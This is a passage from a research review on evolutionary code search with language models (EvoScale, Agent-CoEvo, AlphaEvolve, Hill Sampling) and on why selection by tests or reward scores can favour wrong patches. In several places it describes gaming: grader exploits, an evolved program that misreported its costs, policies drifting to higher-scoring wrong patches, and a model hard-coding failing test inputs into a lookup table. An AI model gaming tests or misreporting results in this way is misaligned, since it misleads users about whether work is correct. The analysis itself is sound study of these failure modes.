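Suppose a patch for the rotated array example adds a rule for lists whose left, middle and right values are equal: search the right half if the target is larger than those values, and the left half otherwise. The patch passes all six tests but misses the 3 in [1, 3, 1, 1, 1] because it searches the right half. It would count as a correct repair in Le and Van's experiment if the suite contained only those six tests. They acknowledge that pass rates may not capture correctness and can lead to overfitting, but they did not use held-out tests to measure how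 often this happened.

### EvoScale: a learned score as fitness

Pass rates are of little use as fitness if no test checks the requested behaviour, as is usual on SWE-bench. EvoScale can instead rank patches with a reward model, which reads the issue (a bug report or feature request), the file and the patch, and outputs a score without running any code. *Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained this model on 56,797 examples of patches for 1,889 issues, with each patch labelled by whether it resolved its issue.

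The basic algorithm is short:

1. The language model writes M patches from the issue and the relevant code.
2. The reward model selects the K patches with the highest scores.
3. The language model receives the issue, the code and those K patches, and writes M new ones.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Zeng and colleagues mostly used M = 10, K = 5 and up to four rounds. The model can revise any of the five patches or combine them, so there is no separate crossover step. The prompt includes only patches from the latest round, which keeps it short enough even when source files are long.

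EvoScale uses Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 model with 32 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on issues paired with the developers' fixes and a written chain of reasoning, the model's results did not improve from round to round when it was given its own earlier patches. Training on more data did not change this.

Zeng and colleagues therefore added "mutation" fine-tuning, in which each training example also contained five earlier patches. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, reviewed the five patches and wrote reasoning that led from them to the developer's fix. After training on such examples from 1,470 issues, the model improved over several rounds when the reward model selected its input patches, but made little progress when the input was five random patches from the previous round.

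Reinforcement learning removed the need for this selection. In this kind of training, the model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards. The objective was to maximise the average value of

R(x, y) − R(x, y′) − λF(y)

where x is the issue, y is the new patch, y′ is an earlier patch from the prompt, and R is the score. F is a penalty for output in the wrong format, not EvolRepair's fitness, and λ sets its weight.

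The model thus receives a reward for the improvement it makes in one round. Rewarding only the final patch would have required running every round before the model received any feedback. The one-step rewards also add up to the overall improvement. For example, if four successive patches score 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3, which sum to 0.5, the total rise from 0.2 to 0.7. In practice, Zeng and colleagues also gave some reward for a high score in itself and for similarity to the text of the developer's fix.

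After this training, the model's patches improved from round to round even when it was shown five randomly chosen earlier patches. A control run that used reinforcement learning without earlier patches or score differences improved the model's first attempts, but its patches did not get better over further rounds.

One example involves xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays. Its `sum` function raised an error when called with a minimum-count option and more than one dimension. All five earlier patches corrected the count calculation but kept the lines above it that raised the error, so the calculation never ran. The new patch removed the error. The model's written review had approved all five earlier patches without mentioning the lines that raised it.

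On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked issues, the trained model resolved 35.8% with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely output at each step, and 41.6% with 50 patches per issue. A 70-billion-parameter model from another group reached 41.0% with 500 samples per issue. These results are now dated, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports 71.4% for a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, when a scoring method chose the best of eight attempts.

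Unlike EvolRepair's percentages, these figures are evidence about generalisation, because the loop did not use the benchmark's tests for each issue. However, evolution does not explain all of the rise from 35.8% to 41.6%. Zeng and colleagues pooled two rounds of 25 patches, discarded those that failed the project's regression tests, ranked the rest by their results on five generated tests, and used the reward model to make the final choice. Applying the same selection to 50 independent attempts would probably have produced some of the gain.

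### Why a rising score does not mean a better patch

Zeng and colleagues prove that EvoScale's scores never fall from one round to the next under an ideal policy that always moves to the patch with the greatest gain in R. Such a policy can do no worse than keep its current patch. The trained model only approximates this policy, although its average score rose in each round of their experiments.

The larger limitation is that R is only the score the reward model gives a patch. Suppose the reward model gives 0.6 to a correct patch and 0.8 to a wrong one that looks more thorough. A policy that moves from the correct patch to the wrong one raises its score by 0.2, which is the kind of improvement the proof guarantees. The result would apply to correctness only if the reward model ranked every correct patch above every wrong one.

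The reward model did not rank the patches that well. When Zeng and colleagues used it to choose among independent attempts, the results became unstable as the number of attempts grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct patch, but also a wrong one with an inflated score. After training on the reward model's score alone, without the reward for similarity to the developer's fix, 404 of 500 patches had valid syntax, down from 427 before reinforcement learning. But 171 were correct, up from 137, so the score was still a useful guide.

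Later reward models have reduced this problem. *SWE-World* (2026) describes one that predicts a test report for each patch before judging it. Using this model to choose among eight attempts raised an agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. With two older reward models, eight attempts yielded only 59.4% and 59.6%, which the paper attributes to these models scoring patches without explicitly checking them.

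A reward model may also do worse on patches unlike those it was trained on. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, a reward model trained mainly on Qwen 3 Coder's work fell 3.8 percentage points short of the best method when scoring another Qwen model's work, and 6.0 points short when scoring Nemotron 3 Ultra's. Two models are too few to establish the cause, but the possibility matters for evolution because each round of selection may shift the population towards patches unlike the reward model's training data.

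The language model can also score its own patches. *PSEARCH* (Hu and Sun, 2026) does this for bugs with few tests, where the pass rate barely reflects partial progress. The model rates each patch out of 100, and the system averages five ratings to reduce noise. Patches that fail to compile or repeat earlier mistakes receive a negative score.

Hu and Sun use these scores to guide a tree search instead of a population. Each patch is a branch of the tree, and the search favours branches with high average scores or few visits. One bug in jsoup, a Java library for web pages, was a function call with its arguments in the wrong order. A genetic search failed to fix it because it discarded the candidates most worth refining, while the tree search fixed it in eight attempts. This is only one bug, and a model that grades its own work may overlook its own mistakes.

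### Evolving patches and tests together

Instead of relying on a learned score, a system can generate tests and improve them alongside the patches. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Tests*, present Agent-CoEvo, which keeps ten code patches and up to ten generated tests for each issue. It begins by discarding any test that passes on the unrepaired code, since such a test does not reproduce the problem. Then it runs every patch against every test and computes two kinds of fitness:

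fitness of a patch = number of patches with identical results (including itself) × number of tests it passes

fitness of a test = sum of the fitness of all patches that pass it

The best patch and the best test survive unchanged. To fill the remaining places, the system chooses parents by comparing random pairs, as GenProg did, and the model writes a child that combines the strengths of two parents.

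The formula treats agreement as a sign of correctness. Independent errors often differ, so several patches that behave identically may well be right. But patches from one model can all rest on the same misreading of the issue. Suppose six of the ten patches make the same mistake and pass the same five tests, while one correct patch passes nine. Each wrong patch has a fitness of 6 × 5 = 30, and the correct one has 1 × 9 = 9. The tests that the wrong patches pass also gain fitness, so the mistake can spread through both populations.

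Even so, the method improved results on hidden tests. With DeepSeek-V3-0324, an early 2025 model, Agent-CoEvo resolved 33.67% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite after one round and 41.33% after five, a gain of 23 issues. The average cost per issue rose from $0.32 to $1.11. After three rounds, the full system resolved 39.33%, compared with 33.33% without the evolving tests and 33.67% without recombination. The version without recombination did no better after three rounds than the full system did after one, which suggests that recombination produced the gain, unless that version also made fewer attempts.

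Li and colleagues illustrate recombination with a bug that made the mathematics library SymPy return a single solution to a system of equations with infinitely many. One parent patch added a condition to an existing check. The other, which was long and convoluted, compared the number of equations with the number of unknowns. The child patch kept the comparison and dropped most of the extra code. However, the first parent was identical to the change proposed in the issue, so it is doubtful that this bug needed recombination. The tests provide a better example. In the second round, one test treated the faulty output as correct, but by the third round the best test correctly required an error.

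Other systems for whole repositories pass different kinds of information between attempts. In *TEX* (2026), a method from Salesforce, several agents each write a patch and a test. The system runs every patch against every test and gives each agent the results for its own work before the next round. *SE-Agent* (2025) revises and recombines trajectories, the full records of what an agent read, tried and changed, so that a new attempt can reuse part of an investigation even if the patch it led to was wrong. Removing either operation lowered its success rate.

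Patches can be combined without a language model. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) presents PatchFusion, which merges patches from a fixed pool by deterministic rules, without running tests. It takes about three milliseconds per bug and can build a patch that was not in the pool. PatchFusion resolved 426 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified (85.2%), though that figure depends on the quality of the pool as well as on the merging.

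## Evolving programs for a score, and what the search adds

A repair loop can stop once a patch passes every test. In a search for a better algorithm, the grader returns a number with no set target, so the search continues until the budget runs out.

### The AlphaEvolve loop

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. An earlier system, FunSearch, evolved single Python functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer system can evolve files of several hundred lines with thousands of attempts.

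The user supplies a seed program and a grader, and marks the parts of the code that the model may change. The invented seed below is for circle packing, a problem that appears in most of the studies in this section. The aim is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, and make the sum of their radii as large as possible.

```python
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def pack(n):
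    return [(0.5, 0.5, 0.0)] * n       # x, y and radius of each circle
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

def evaluate():
    circles = pack(26)
    if not valid(circles):             # inside the square, no overlaps
        return {"score": -1}
    return {"score": sum(radius for x, y, radius in circles)}
```

This seed places 26 circles of radius zero at the centre of the square, which is legal and scores 0. A seed can be this crude as long as it runs. Each round of the search then has five steps:

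1. The system picks a parent program from its archive, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from the task description, these programs and their scores.
3. The model proposes changes to the parent as diffs, each consisting of a block of existing code and the code to replace it. If the program is short, the model can rewrite all of it instead.
4. The grader scores the new program. It can begin with easy cases and drop a program that does badly on them, which saves time on the harder ones.
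5. The new program and its scores go into the archive.

An archive that kept only the top scorers might soon fill with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve's archive therefore borrows from two older techniques. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best program in each cell, so a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher. The island technique evolves separate populations that occasionally exchange programs. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, uses both. It usually picks a parent from the highest-scoring programs but sometimes from the whole history of the run, as Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*.

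On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer, rather than evolving the answer directly. Novikov and colleagues gave each program a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. Programs like these contain many numbers, such as step sizes and restart counts, and adjusting them can change the score without changing the method.

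Where the markers are placed determines what the search can find. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's paying users, warns against allowing so little to change that a grid search, which tries every combination of a few settings, could do the same job.

Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, sped up an expert-written library that computes on encrypted data. For one of the two encryption schemes they worked on, the grader encrypted random inputs, ran each new program on them, decrypted the results and rejected any program whose results were wrong. The remaining programs scored higher the faster they ran on Google's own chips. Within 24 hours, using 100 chips, AlphaEvolve cut the time for the scheme's main operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. The largest saving came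 from removing a number conversion that the data did not need. A programmer still reviews the best program before it goes into the library.

### What the edits do

A final score does not show whether a run found a new method or only better settings for an old one. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues investigated this in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) by recording 121 runs of 100 rounds each in a dataset called EvoTrace. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++. Five models wrote the edits, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

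The runs used four frameworks, with OpenEvolve as the reference. ShinkaEvolve is designed to use fewer attempts by rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones, GEPA has the model write down lessons from earlier results, and EvoX changes its own search strategy during the run.

Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types.

| Type of edit | What changes | Example from the runs |
|---|---|---|
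| Hyperparameter tuning | Numbers or settings only | A slightly different cooling rate in a randomised search |
| Local refinement | Part of an existing routine | A bonus for cells at the boundary in a scoring formula |
| Architectural change | A core block gives way to a different approach | A formula replaces a scan over many candidates |
| Composition | A new component joins the existing ones | An extra kind of move in a search over plans |
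| Efficiency | Same behaviour at lower cost | A partial sort replaces a full one |
| Bug fix | A hidden defect | A check on a return value that the parent ignored |
| Pruning | A phase or feature disappears | No final round of random shaking |
| Refactor | Layout of the code, not its behaviour | A type definition moves above the code that uses it |
| External dependency | An imported library | An optimiser built on the JAX library |

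A language model labelled every edit, and about two-thirds of the edits received more than one label. On a sample of 200 edits, the model's labels exactly matched a human's 74.5% of the time.

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score above the parent's. Pelleriti and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is the odds of improvement for edits with a label divided by the odds for edits without it. The ratio was 3.58 for external dependencies, 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural change. For example, if 20% of edits without a label improved the score, a ratio of 1.55 would mean that about 28% of edits with it did. The figure for external dependencies is the least reliable, because it is based on 104 edits and this was the one label on which the model and the human agreed poorly.

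The mismatch between common and useful edits is also smaller than these ratios suggest. Tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score for the run as among all edits. Beating the parent is easier than setting a new best, since some parents are bad. For example, the refactor in the table raised its program's score by 9,248 points, probably because the parent had not compiled.

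In the median run, about 30% of the lines that the models added restored a line that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, an edit deleted the line `cooling_rate = 0.99992`. Later edits restored it within five rounds, deleted it again four rounds later, and restored it again five rounds after that. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs.

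Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to their appendix, the 30% also includes lines with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing. The share of exact copies must be lower. Restoring a line can also be sensible if its replacement turned out worse. The edit format seems to matter too. On one contest problem, lines restored with only their numbers changed made up 20% of changed code when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote diffs, but 2% when it rewrote whole programs.

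Most rounds contributed nothing to the final result. The median winning program was only six edits from the seed on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems.

To test whether breakthroughs were luck, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had set a new best score and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but almost never matched the original program, and their median score was 76% of the original's. This doesn't show that the gain is broadly reproducible, as they conclude. If a parent scored 90 and its breakthrough child 100, a replay that scored 76 would have scored lower than the parent. In one of their examples, replays reached 96% of the breakthrough's score by going back to something like the parent.

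In the most informative experiment, Pelleriti and colleagues replaced the later rounds with ordinary parameter tuning. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a model choose up to eight numbers in each to adjust. They then tested 24 combinations using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. No language model changed the code further.

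Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 programs, Pelleriti and colleagues also compared the tuned score with the best score from the full run, and tuning matched or beat it for 13. The largest gain was on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the same run reached 0.886.

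Late rounds on such problems therefore seem to be an inefficient way of adjusting numbers. The early rounds did more than this, since they produced the programs that the optimiser tuned. The tuning result covers only the mathematical problems. On the contest problems, some of the apparent gains vanished on private tests.

### Evolution against independent sampling

Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution improves on independent sampling by comparing AlphaEvolve with a version that gave the model the same initial program every time. They used matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (finding the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping). The full system did clearly better on both, averaged over three runs.

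AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on the previous best of 49. One of the search programs it evolved for matrix multiplication was the result of 15 mutations, including changes to the optimiser, the starting values and the objective. A model would be unlikely to write all of these changes in one attempt, which suggests why the evolutionary search helps.

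Cheaper experiments have favoured simple methods. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested ShinkaEvolve and two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using Gemini 2.5 models from 2025 and a budget of $20 per method for each problem. One simpler method was independent sampling. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, shows the model randomly selected earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores.

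Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. Each of these simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten contest problems, with 50 programs per problem. Independent sampling did worse in machine-learning competitions, where it matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, in only two of ten. Sequential conditioned sampling did so in six, so showing the model earlier programs seems to have helped there, even without selecting them by score.

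On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, far more than the 438 found by both simple methods or the 402 found by ShinkaEvolve. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so evolution may not explain the difference. But the three methods' equal results at $20 don't show that they would remain equal with a larger budget.

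Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and single runs are a poor guide to which method is best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve (a variant that adapts its search as it runs) 40 times each on five problems, with 200 rounds per run. They recorded every score, so they could estimate the result to expect from any smaller number of runs or rounds.

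On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve had the best expected score from one run, at 0.0304 to EvoX's 0.0296, but EvoX led on the best of 40 runs, at 0.0352 to 0.0350. More runs also moved EvoX from last place to first on Cloudcast, a problem about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, although a later check found that its top program had misreported its costs. Rankings of frameworks therefore need to specify the budget. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its framework beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched budgets, but the order could change with more runs.

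The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a budget of about 800 programs on PRISM, a problem about scheduling requests to language models, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 rounds. The choice made little difference here, because even 40 full runs barely did better than one run for either framework.

### Counting tokens instead of attempts

Studies usually give evolution and independent sampling the same number of attempts. This favours evolution, because its prompts contain the program to edit and part of the archive, while the prompt for an independent attempt contains only the task description. In a second study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Evolution used an average of 23,000 to 34,000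 tokens per attempt, depending on the framework, and independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, an evolutionary attempt used about six times as many tokens as an independent one.

They then compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, after removing grader exploits. With GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, evolution led by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of problem and framework, and by 23 to 28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. The table also includes two smaller experiments with other 2025 models. Each range covers the three frameworks.

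| Problem | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% | not tested |
| Cloudcast | −1 to 5% | not tested | 53 to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2 to 4% | not tested | 15 to 25% |
| PRISM | about 0% | not tested | 6 to 15% |

*Evolution's lead over independent sampling at equal tokens*

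Oved and colleagues argue that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of counting attempts instead of tokens. However, switching to tokens only reduced its average lead with GPT-5 mini from 9% to 7%. Evolution was already within 5% of independent sampling on 11 of the 15 combinations when both made the same number of attempts. Giving independent sampling about six times as many attempts didn't help it much because its scores had nearly stopped rising. The last doubling of samples added between 0 and 3.6%, depending on the problem.

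Evolution's scores were still rising when the comparison ended. Oved and colleagues had 8,000 independent samples per problem and stopped each comparison once evolution had used as many tokens as those samples, which covered only about a fifth of the recorded evolution. They acknowledge that this favours sampling and that the leads in the table are lower bounds.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led on all nine combinations tested, by an average of 30%, which is stronger evidence against the idea that evolution adds little. On Cloudcast, evolution was near parity with one model and led by more than 50% with another. How much evolution helps therefore seems to depend on the model too, although the Haiku results had suggested that the problem determines it.

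A lead of a few per cent can also be large for a particular problem. AlphaEvolve raised the record for circle packing from 2.6340 to 2.6358, an improvement of less than 0.1%. A method that trails by 4% on that problem is far below the record, even if it produces a usable packing for much less money.

### Which parts of evolution help

Evolutionary search builds on earlier programs and maintains a varied archive of them, while independent sampling does neither. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested a method that builds on earlier programs without keeping such an archive. They sampled 64 or 512 separate edits to the best program so far from the model, adopted the best result if it scored at least as well as that program, and repeated. They compared this with making separate edits to the original program, using the same number of model responses for both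 methods.

On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. The best packing scored 2.635983, slightly more than AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. That run used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, and took 14 rounds of 512 edits and less than five hours on eight GPUs. Hill Sampling also did best on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which concerns how little a function can overlap with shifted copies of its complement. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, it had no significant advantage over repeated edits to the original program.

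Beck and colleagues used the Erdős problem to test the usual additions to such a search. They tried editing several top programs instead of one, adding programs unlike the best ones, evolving separate subpopulations, and showing the model the output of its code. Each of these lowered the average result. The evidence is limited to one problem, one model and three runs per method, but it suggests that most of evolution's benefit here came from editing a good program.

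Hill Sampling always revises the highest-scoring program, which REx was designed to avoid. That may be safer here because the radii in a circle packing can grow by tiny amounts, so small improvements are available more often. With 512 edits per round, the search also tries many different changes before choosing one to build on.

Gupta and colleagues found that this greedy approach is a good starting point but not always the best choice. They started from a search that always edits the best program and built up OpenEvolve and a tree-search method piece by piece. They tested the resulting 30 versions on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million attempts. Occasionally editing an older program helped on some combinations and hurt on others, and a larger archive alone gave no significant gain. Tree search helped particularly on the Heilbronn problem. No version was reliably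 best, and versions of OpenEvolve with more components generally did worse than simpler ones.

However, scores early in a run predicted the final score. Gupta and colleagues therefore started several methods at once, dropped the runs with weaker early scores and gave their remaining budget to the stronger ones. This did better than committing to one method chosen at random.

How people set up a problem can matter more than any of these choices. In an experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them. They also rewrote one of the nine mathematical problems, an inequality where a lower number is better, to allow a wider class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 on the original version, and all three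 reached 0.3482 on the rewritten one for the same $20.

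## Why selection by tests can favour wrong patches

With more attempts, a search is more likely to find a patch that passes every visible test, or a program that sets a new best score. But the patch or program isn't necessarily more likely to be right, because selection keeps whatever passes, including some wrong patches.

### The first patch that passes

Suppose a model makes independent attempts at a bug until one passes all the visible tests. Assume for now that correct patches always pass. Each attempt is correct with probability p, wrong but passing with probability q, and failing with probability 1 − p − q. The system discards the failed attempts.

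The first attempt is a correct patch with probability p. For the search to end with a correct patch on the second attempt, the first must fail and the second must be correct, which has probability (1 − p − q) × p. Adding up all the possible stopping points gives

p + (1 − p − q)p + (1 − p − q)²p + … = p ÷ (p + q)

Failed attempts can be ignored, because the result depends only on the share of passing attempts that are correct.

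If each generated patch has probability p = 0.05 of being correct and q = 0.02 of being wrong but passing the tests, the first passing patch is correct with probability 0.05 ÷ 0.07, or 71%. On a harder bug, p might be only 0.005 while q is still 0.02. The first passing patch is then correct only 20% of the time.

Limiting the search to N attempts affects the probability of finding a passing patch, which is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N, but does not change these percentages. For the harder bug, the probability of finding a passing patch is 2.5% with one attempt and 92% with 100, but in either case a passing patch has a four in five chance of being wrong.

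Testing is still very useful here, since a single untested attempt at the harder bug would be correct only 0.5% of the time. But the tests limit how accurate selection can be, however many patches are tried. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) describes the same limit for language models that check answers, where accuracy with unlimited attempts approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct.

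*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a more general formula that allows for correct patches failing the tests. Only correct patches that pass count towards p. If a test accepted only one wording of an error message and half the correct patches used another, p for the easier bug would fall from 0.05 to 0.025, and the ceiling from 71% to 56%.

Iyengar also proves that the ceiling has little effect when the number of attempts is small. With five attempts at the easier bug, the search ends with a correct patch 21.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% if no wrong patch could pass the tests. With 100 attempts, the figures are 71% and 99%.

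Most projects have both easy and hard bugs. The table shows the expected results for 100 bugs, half like the easier one and half like the harder one.

| Attempts allowed per bug | Plausible patches | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 10 | 37.0 | 20.7 | 16.3 | 44% |
| 100 | 96.0 | 44.9 | 51.1 | 53% |

Raising the limit from 10 attempts to 100 adds about 24 correct patches and 35 wrong ones. The easier bugs mostly get patches early, so many of the later patches are for harder bugs, where a patch that passes the tests is least likely to be correct.

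Whether the extra attempts are worth making depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. If a correct patch does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does c units of harm, accepting a passing patch does more good than harm on average only if its chance of being correct is above c ÷ (1 + c). That threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 80% when c is 4.

### What happened with real models

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks. The tasks involve writing a new function instead of a patch, but selection by tests works the same way. Both benchmarks have extended versions with many more tests, so the original tests could serve as the visible tests and the extended ones as the held-out tests. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

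One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model called CodeGen wrote a function that returned them but also converted each to a whole number. The function passed the visible tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used these to estimate how accurate each model would be with unlimited attempts if it submitted a program that passed the visible tests. The estimates were lower for weaker models. In many cases, even unlimited attempts would not have brought a weaker model up to the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested.

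Test quality varied by task. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. Models differed more on these tasks than on the full benchmarks.

A simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B illustrates why later passes are less trustworthy. Stroebl and colleagues divided the HumanEval tasks into easy ones (58%), where an attempt was correct 87% of the time, and hard ones (42%), where it was correct 13% of the time. A wrong program had a 25% chance of passing the tests in either group. With these values, a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on easy tasks but only 37% of the time on hard ones, and later passes are more likely to come from hard tasks.

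The kind of task is unknown at the start, but each failure is evidence that it is hard. The probability of a hard task rises from 42% to 83% after one failure and to 97% after two. The probability that the first program to pass is correct therefore falls with each failure, from 84% on the first attempt to 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts.

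Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best limit on attempts from the real programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was small, the best limit was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, because their share of wrong programs rose slowly. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this slow rise.

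Iyengar found on three coding benchmarks that wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass the tests. Stronger models can still have higher performance ceilings because they also make fewer mistakes. For example, if a weak model is correct 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, 69% of its passing programs are correct. If a strong model is correct 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass, 95% of its passing programs are correct. The strong model's advantage would shrink on problems that are hard for it too.

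### Many candidates and few tests

So far q has been a given number. It depends on how wrong the patches are and how many tests they have to pass.

A patch that gives the wrong answer on 10% of inputs passes a test on a randomly chosen input with probability 0.9, and passes 20 such tests with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. So 20 tests will usually catch it. But if a search produces 50 patches that are each this wrong, on average about six of them will pass all 20.

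The general version of this calculation is a standard result in learning theory. Let N be the number of candidate patches and m the number of tests. Call a patch bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction e of inputs. Each bad patch passes all the tests with probability at most (1 − e)^m, and there are at most N bad patches, so

chance that any bad patch passes ≤ N × (1 − e)^m

With N = 50, e = 0.1 and m = 20, the right-hand side is about 6, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. Lowering it to 5% takes 66 tests. With 5,000 candidates it takes 110, only 44 more tests for a hundred times as many candidates. Ruling out rarer errors takes far more tests. With 50 candidates, the same 5% bound takes 688 tests for patches that are wrong on more than 1% of inputs.

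This is fairly good news for large searches, but it relies on three assumptions:

- The tests are independent random draws from the inputs the program will meet in use.
- Each test checks the answer correctly.
- The candidates do not depend on the tests.

Real test suites seldom satisfy the first assumption, which can make them better or worse at catching bugs. The original leap-year function is wrong for only three years in every 400, so it would pass 20 tests on random years 86% of the time. A developer who knows the rule would test 1900 and catch the bug. But 20 tests that all exercise the same case may catch little more than one would, which was part of the problem with KLEE's tests for the median function.

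The libtiff scripts that did not check the output image violated the second assumption. A patch could pass any number of these scripts and still produce the wrong image on every input.

Feedback undermines the third assumption, to an extent that depends on what the feedback reveals. If the model is not shown the tests and is told only that each patch failed, its tenth patch is whatever it would write after nine failures, no matter which tests those patches failed. Ten rounds therefore still count as ten candidates, and the bound holds with N = 10.

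Now suppose the model learns how many of 20 tests each patch passed. A failed patch can score anywhere from 0 to 19, and each score might lead to a different next patch. Over ten rounds, the model could write any of more than 500 billion patches, depending on the scores. The bound has to count them all because the test results determine which ones the model writes. Adding tests adds possible scores, so the number of patches to count grows with the suite. Keeping the risk of accepting a patch that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs below 5% would take 571 tests, compared with 51 when the model learns only that its patch failed.

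If the feedback includes the failing inputs and their expected outputs, a model can copy them into a lookup table. Given enough rounds, that table will pass any number of tests but give wrong outputs for almost all other inputs.

These are worst cases, because a model normally uses a failing input to find the bug, which makes a correct patch more likely too. Let p be the chance that a generated patch is correct, and q the chance that it passes the tests but is wrong. Refinement makes a passing patch more likely to be correct if it raises p by a larger factor than q, and less likely if it raises q by a larger factor. Suppose feedback on the easier bug raises p from 0.05 to 0.15 and q from 0.02 to 0.10. The search finds correct patches much sooner, but the chance that a passing patch is correct falls from 71% to 60%. Ahmed and colleagues saw a change in this direction, with a higher overfitting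 rate after refinement against generated tests.

Evolution can add to the problem because a wrong patch that survives selection appears in later prompts. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that learn from their own accepted results, describes how such errors can shape what a system generates next and so reinforce themselves. The candidates in the bound then depend on one another as well as on the tests. If 50 patches share one mistake that affects 10% of inputs, about six will still pass 20 random tests on average, but either all 50 will pass, with a probability of 12%, or none will.

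### The best of many noisy scores

A search for a faster program or a better algorithm compares scores, which often depend partly on luck. For instance, the same program can take slightly longer on one run than on another. The program with the highest score is likely to have been lucky, so its score tends to overstate its quality.

Suppose every program in a search has a true speed of 100, and each measurement adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5, so that about two-thirds of measurements fall between 95 and 105. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best measurement is on average:

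| Programs measured | Average best score | True speed of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 107.7 | 100 |
| 100 | 112.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 116.2 | 100 |

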